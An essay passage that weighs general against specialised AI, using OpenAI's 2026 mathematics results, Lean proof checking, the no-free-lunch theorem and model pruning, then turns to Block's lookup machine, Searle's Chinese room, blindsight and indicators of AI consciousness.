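The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The prompt told the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing time at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few results didn't come from this procedure, including a major theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed.

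*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the open research problems the model tried. The 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that one AI-generated ranking lists as the most important in mathematics.

These results show that a general system can do mathematics that no specialised system is known to have done, but not that its knowledge of other subjects helped. OpenAI's models also get a great deal of mathematical training, so a fair test would compare one with a model of the same size trained with the same computing power on mathematics alone. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* presents the view that smaller models tuned for mathematics, with more supporting software, are more likely to be the future, partly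 because big models are expensive to run. Expense seems a weak objection so far, since OpenAI estimated that finding all ten of its August results would cost about $2,000 at its prices for the Sol model.

### What the models still need proof checkers for

In AlphaGeometry, the narrow engine wrote the proof and the language model only made suggestions. Recent general models write the whole proof, and a narrow program checks it, usually using Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone has to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean code, and a computer then checks that every step follows by fixed rules.

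The models don't seem to need Lean to find proofs. OpenAI's olympiad model did not use it, as members of the Lean community noted at the time (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025). The August model found its ten results before translating them into Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours, and translating and checking the solution took another 17.

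People need Lean much more, because they can't read proofs as fast as models can write them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, rests on sound mathematics. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code is about a million lines. A committee of five physicists concluded that the code stated the right problem, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

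About 45% of the October manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs, according to Retraction Watch.

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves what the paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, according to a passage from Xena's post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper answers a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Navier–Stokes code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics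 does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. A person or a general model still has to compare a formal statement with what mathematicians meant by it.

### The case for specialisation

The success of general models in mathematics is awkward for the view that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, February 2026) gives three main reasons for this view.

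One argument is that human intelligence is not general. Evolution made us good at what mattered for survival, and we overlook the tasks we can't do because we rarely attempt them. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues say he is bad at chess by any standard except a human one. People are also much worse than bats at navigating by echoes.

Another reason is the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. The last is that resources are finite, so a system that spreads them over unrelated tasks has fewer for each. Training on one task can also make it worse at another. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

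Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure a system by how fast it learns new skills, including useful ones that people can't acquire. This measure is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, although they refuse to call such a system general.

In December 2025 LeCun made an earlier version of the argument on a podcast, saying that there was no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess,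 he thought it more remarkable that people had invented the game at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply to the point about Turing machines, which relies on a very weak test of generality. A laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger. Humans evolved to hunt and gather, but they also devised board games, aircraft and number theory. A system can be general in this sense and still be mediocre at many of the things it does.

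### Whether there is no free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. A small prediction example shows how it works. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, which gives eight possible rules. A learner is told that the first two answers are both 1 and has to predict the third. Two rules fit, 111 and 110, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true whatever the first two answers are. Averaged over all eight rules, a learner that predicts that patterns will continue is right half the time, and so is one that predicts that they will break.

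Averaged over all possible problems, a specialist does no better than a general learner, and neither does better than random guessing. A specialist has an advantage only when its assumptions fit the problems it gets. But a general learner can have the same kind of advantage if problems in many subjects have something in common, such as simple patterns that tend to continue.

Most possible rules have no pattern. There are 2^100 possible yes-or-no rules for 100 inputs but fewer than 2^90 descriptions shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one rule in 1,000 has a description more than ten bits shorter than the 100-bit list of its answers. Hardly anyone needs a machine that can learn patternless rules. The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other on all possible problems, but Hassabis wasn't defending one. It doesn't count against a single system that is very good at everything people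 care about.

The argument from finite resources doesn't depend on the theorem and is more persuasive. If two systems have the same budget, and learning to do laundry doesn't help a system predict protein shapes, the system trained only on proteins should predict those shapes better. But both conditions can fail. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Budgets also differ, because a company that sells one model to programmers, translators and lawyers can afford to train a much larger model than one that sells only a theorem prover.

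Specialised systems still beat general ones at chess, perhaps because chess has exact rules and unlimited practice games, while an open problem in mathematics may need an idea from an unexpected field. If so, neither kind of system is better at every task.

Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialised parts inside itself. Many language models do something like this when they send each token to a few of their "experts". But if this counts as a success for specialisation, the argument is no longer a reason to build a separate system for each task.

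### Cutting a general model down

If a general model contains specialised parts, engineers might be able to keep the parts needed for one job and discard the rest. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the two main methods for doing this. Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", including the probability the teacher assigns to each possible answer. If the teacher gives a badly written 7 a 10% chance of being a 1, the student gets more information than it would from the label "7" alone.

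In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) compared pruning and distillation with training a small network from scratch. They started with a network of 2,400 internal neurons that recognised handwritten digits, and tried to make the smallest network that could still recognise the even digits with 97% accuracy. Distillation and training from scratch needed at least 25 neurons, about 1% of the original, to do this reliably, while pruning could do it with fewer.

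They also pruned a one-billion-parameter language model so that it only had to predict Python code. They removed up to 80% of the neurons outside its attention mechanism, and further training on Python restored the lost performance. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning the general model worked better than training a small model from scratch or by distillation.

An 80% cut is within the range that Robin Hanson guessed for a brain copied into software and put to a single job. But Hanson pictured separate tools, most of them idle, and the pruning results don't fit that picture well. After the extra training, models that had lost neurons at random did about as well as those that had lost the neurons that seemed least useful for Python, so the skill was apparently spread through the network. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned models could still do,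 so it isn't clear how narrow they had become.

In smaller networks that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks, pruning to keep one group often left part of the other intact. Michaud and colleagues separated the two by training further on one group with a penalty for using many neurons. Skills that are tangled in a trained network may therefore still be separable.

Another way to extract a skill is to write it down. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), a program studies records of a model's attempts at a type of task and writes 40 to 130 lines of advice, at a cost of about $1 to $2.50. On a text simulation of household chores, the advice raised one model's score from 0.57 to 0.79 without lengthy reasoning. With lengthy reasoning and no advice, the model scored 0.71. On another set of tasks, the same model still did worse with the advice than with lengthy reasoning. The advice is short,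 but a general model has to read it, just as a little man had to follow the instructions in Fodor's rulebook for tying shoes.

Whether a small model could have learned its skill without a general model is a separate question. The best small translation models, for example, began as general language models. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task. A network receives a row of 64 zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions is odd or even, without information about which positions matter. This is very hard to learn gradually, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing.

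Forty networks trained only on this task, and none learned it within two billion examples. Another 40 trained on a mixture of this task and four easier ones, each about a different four of the 16 positions. Of these, 27 learned the hard task, usually within 200 million examples. A network that can already do the four easier tasks only has to combine their answers. So a narrow skill can be small once a network has it, and still be nearly impossible to learn by training on that skill alone.

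Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and don't know how common the effect is in real tasks. Training on four well-chosen easier tasks was also enough, which is far less than broad training. Some skills clearly don't need even that, since AlphaGeometry's language model learned to choose useful points when trained only on geometry.

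## Whether performing a task requires understanding or awareness

We can judge a theorem prover or a translation program by its results. Some philosophers think a system could get every result right and still lack a mind, because it had no understanding or awareness. If they are right, a specialised algorithm might be able to perform a task even though people use understanding to do it.

### A machine that looks up its replies

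In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test by looking up everything it says. A large team writes down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

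Nobody could build this machine. With 1,000 choices for each word, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible conversations of just 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block's own example has 100 sentences with 10^15 possibilities for each, which makes 10^1500 conversations. The team could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but the judge's 50 sentences would still allow 10^750 conversations.

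Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. One conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, so his argument doesn't require anyone to build the machine. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

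A man can play chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copy each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His moves will be excellent, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The machine is also an extreme case of the collection claim, since it stores a solution for every conversation. Choosing between the solutions is easy here because the team has anticipated everything the judge could type.

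*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block admits that the machine could not discuss the latest news unless its programmers updated it, but Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and he was intelligent. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the view that a system's inner workings don't matter as long as its outputs depend on its inputs as a person's do. On this view, even a huge set of spreadsheets that looked up the right movement for every pattern of signals from a body's senses would have a mind. This view is consistent, but most people would probably find it harder to believe than Block's conclusion.

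### Whether compression amounts to understanding

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid exponential growth in searching. Daniel Dennett used this idea against Block, suggesting that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without such growth. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because avoiding such growth is a condition on how the system works inside.

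Any machine that people can build has to compress. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can't contain a separate entry for each of 10^300 conversations. It can still memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that neural networks can learn the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to find. They suggest starting by assuming that a language model is a lookup machine, then seeing whether the evidence refutes this.

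An experiment with the board game Othello counts against this assumption. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They left out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested the model on games of every kind, 99.98% of its moves were legal, about the same as for a model trained with no games left out. A lookup table would have had no entries for many of those positions.

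The writer Ted Chiang compares language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that they keep a compressed copy of its text and fill in the gaps. *Representation in large language models* treats this compression as a way models might form representations, rather than as an alternative to representation. One can compress a multiplication table, for instance, by replacing it with a method of multiplying, which also works for numbers outside the table.

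But a pocket calculator contains such a method, and few people think it understands numbers. A short rule can also be wrong. BERT, an early language model, tended to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from the same words, as if "the dog chased the cat" meant that the cat chased the dog. The rule worked on common tests, so the mistake didn't show in BERT's scores.

Compression seems closer to understanding when the same knowledge can be used for many purposes. A driver with a map of Toronto can get from any point in the city to any other, while a driver who has memorised one route is lost when it closes. This kind of understanding doesn't need a full mind. The Othello model may understand Othello a little in this way, although it can do nothing else.

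### The Chinese room

John Searle meant something stronger by understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with a story in Chinese, some questions about it, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he produces answers that people outside can't tell from a native speaker's. The story might be about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Searle would know from an English version that the man didn't eat the hamburger, but he gives the correct answer in Chinese without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger.

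Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since in his Chinese room thought experiment he does everything the computer does without understanding Chinese. His argument applies however short and general the program's rules are, so compression does not answer it. He thinks connecting the room to a robot's cameras and motors wouldn't produce understanding either, because he would only receive and send more symbols.

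The best-known objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which says that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. A letter in The New York Review of Books describes this as a distinction between levels. The reply also fits homuncular functionalism, in which parts that lack an ability are supposed to explain it together.

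Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. If someone replies that a subsystem in his head does understand Chinese, he objects that it has only rules for which symbol follows which. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

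Searle's comparison with the stomach is weak because a stomach, unlike the system, can't answer questions about restaurants. The systems reply shows that Searle can't infer what the system understands from what he understands. But he is right that the reply gives no positive reason to think the system understands Chinese.

The two sides also disagree about collections of narrow programs. Suppose the room contains separate rulebooks for stories, arithmetic and chess. For Searle, adding more rulebooks produces no understanding, even if one of them is for choosing between the others. On the systems reply, a collection might understand something that none of its programs does, but only if the programs form a single system. If a note in Chinese warns that the building is on fire, Searle will pass back a suitable reply but won't leave, because nothing he handles in Chinese affects his other beliefs.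 Unconnected programs are isolated in the same way, since what one processes has no effect on the others.

### Blindsight

Something similar seems to happen in people with blindsight. Most signals from the eyes go first to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. People who lose this area on one side say they can't see anything in the opposite half of their field of view, but some can still respond to what is there if an experimenter makes them guess.

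The best-known patient is DB, whom Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues tested in the 1970s. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that DB was only slightly accurate when he moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but much more accurate when he reached for the spot with a finger, especially if the target was large. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. In a two-choice test with 30 trials, someone who is guessing gets about 15 right on average, and gets 24 or more in only about one in 1,400 such tests.

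Another patient, GY, injured his visual cortex in a road accident when he was young. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which he had to report the opposite of what was shown, such as answering "right" when an arrow pointed left. He did no better than chance, although he could do the ordinary version of the task. He could use the visual information to respond directly, but he apparently could not combine it with a new instruction.

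Researchers disagree about whether blindsight patients lack visual awareness. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that they see very poorly and are too cautious to call it seeing. Suppose, for example, that a patient's visual signal averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is one, and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she says she sees a light only when the signal is above 3, she will deny seeing about 98% of the lights. But if she has to choose which of two times a light appeared, she can pick the time with the stronger signal and, with the same poor vision, be right 76% of the time.

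Results from some patients fit the view that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a woman known as SL, who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex. When she could answer only "seen" or "guessed", she showed ordinary blindsight. When she could rate clarity on a scale with several levels, she did better than chance only if she reported some awareness. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reached a similar conclusion about a patient called GR.

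Caution doesn't fully explain blindsight. In the calculation, both tests would show that the patient's sensitivity was 1 after correcting for caution. But Derrien and colleagues report that blindsight patients are more sensitive in forced-choice tests than in yes-or-no tests, even after this kind of correction. Patients also report awareness only on their sighted side when experimenters make the task equally hard on both sides. However, *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* notes that GY's sensitivity in yes-or-no tests was above zero. Blindsight is therefore good evidence that awareness can decline much more than performance, but weaker evidence that anyone sees with no awareness at all.

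The opposite pattern, awareness without accurate performance, may also exist. Derrien and colleagues describe a group of patients, half of whom accurately reported feeling that something was present in their blind field but did no better than chance in forced-choice tests. If other researchers confirm this, it would complete a double dissociation between awareness and performance.

Blindsight offers limited support for the claim that tasks have narrow solutions. It shows at most that people can do simple visual tasks, such as pointing, without reporting any experience. People with blindsight do these tasks much worse than sighted people, though a monkey without a primary visual cortex learned to do a great deal by sight after daily training. Nobody has found a patient who does complex tasks, such as planning dinners or writing proofs, without reporting any experience.

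### Integration and the indicators of consciousness

GY's failure to reverse the arrows is what we would expect if conscious information is information that the rest of the mind can use. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) defends a version of global workspace theory and compares consciousness to fame. A novelist is about to appear on a magazine cover and a popular television show when an earthquake takes over the news. He never becomes famous, because fame consists of its effects on other people. Similarly, Dennett thinks that for a piece of information to be conscious just is for it to be available to many specialised processes in the brain, and that consciousness is not a further effect of this availability. Block disagrees and distinguishes experience itself from the availability.

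The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory treats integration differently. It identifies consciousness with the degree to which the causes and effects within a whole system go beyond those of its parts taken separately. Under this theory, ten programs running on ten unconnected computers would have no shared consciousness, however capable they were. Connecting them with more software would make little difference, because the theory applies to the physical machine, and ordinary computers have very little integration of this kind.

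Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose a way to assess machines without first settling which theory is true. They derive indicators from several scientific theories and use them to adjust how probable it is that a system is conscious. An earlier report by the same group, which Simon and Long (2023) summarise in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, listed 14 indicators, including four from global workspace theory. Those four would apply to three kinds of system roughly as follows:

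| Indicator | Single-task system | Bundle of separate systems | Specialists with a shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised parts that can work at the same time | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| A workspace with limited room, so that the parts compete for it | No | No | Yes |
| Broadcast of the workspace's contents to every part | No | No | Yes |
| Use of the workspace to consult the parts one after another | No | No | Depends on the design |

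A bundle therefore does little better than a single program, however many tasks it covers. Narrow systems can still satisfy some of the other indicators. The Tiny Recursive Model meets one by processing the same input repeatedly as it revises its answer to a puzzle. A driverless taxi might meet another, which concerns having a body and modelling how its movements change what it senses. The indicators only change the probability that a system is conscious, so a system with a workspace could satisfy all four in the table and still not be conscious.

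The method examines how a system works because conversation with it is poor evidence of whether it is conscious. A language model learns from people's descriptions of their experiences, so it would probably talk about having experiences whether or not it had any. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* adds that companies instruct their models to deny being conscious, which makes the denials unreliable too.

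### Whether the material matters

Most theories behind the indicators assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts this assumption with biological naturalism, the view that consciousness requires a living body or brain. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* uses biological naturalism to question both the indicators and our ability to judge whether a particular machine is conscious.

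Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and that Martians made of different material might think too. But he thought that a thinking machine must share the brain's power to produce understanding, and that a program doesn't provide this power. In his view, a computer simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would copy the pattern of the cells' activity but not the understanding that this activity causes.

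Block has since given a simpler reason for caution, which Pelczar quotes. The only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back, and Block thinks it would be foolish to assume that this is unimportant. But those systems have many other things in common, such as being alive, having evolved, and having brains that seem to share information widely. We can't tell which of these features matter by looking only at systems that have them all.

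If biological naturalism is right, none of the systems in the table is conscious when it runs on an ordinary computer. Adding a shared workspace might make one of them much better at planning a dinner, but it would not bring it any closer to experiencing the taste of the stew.
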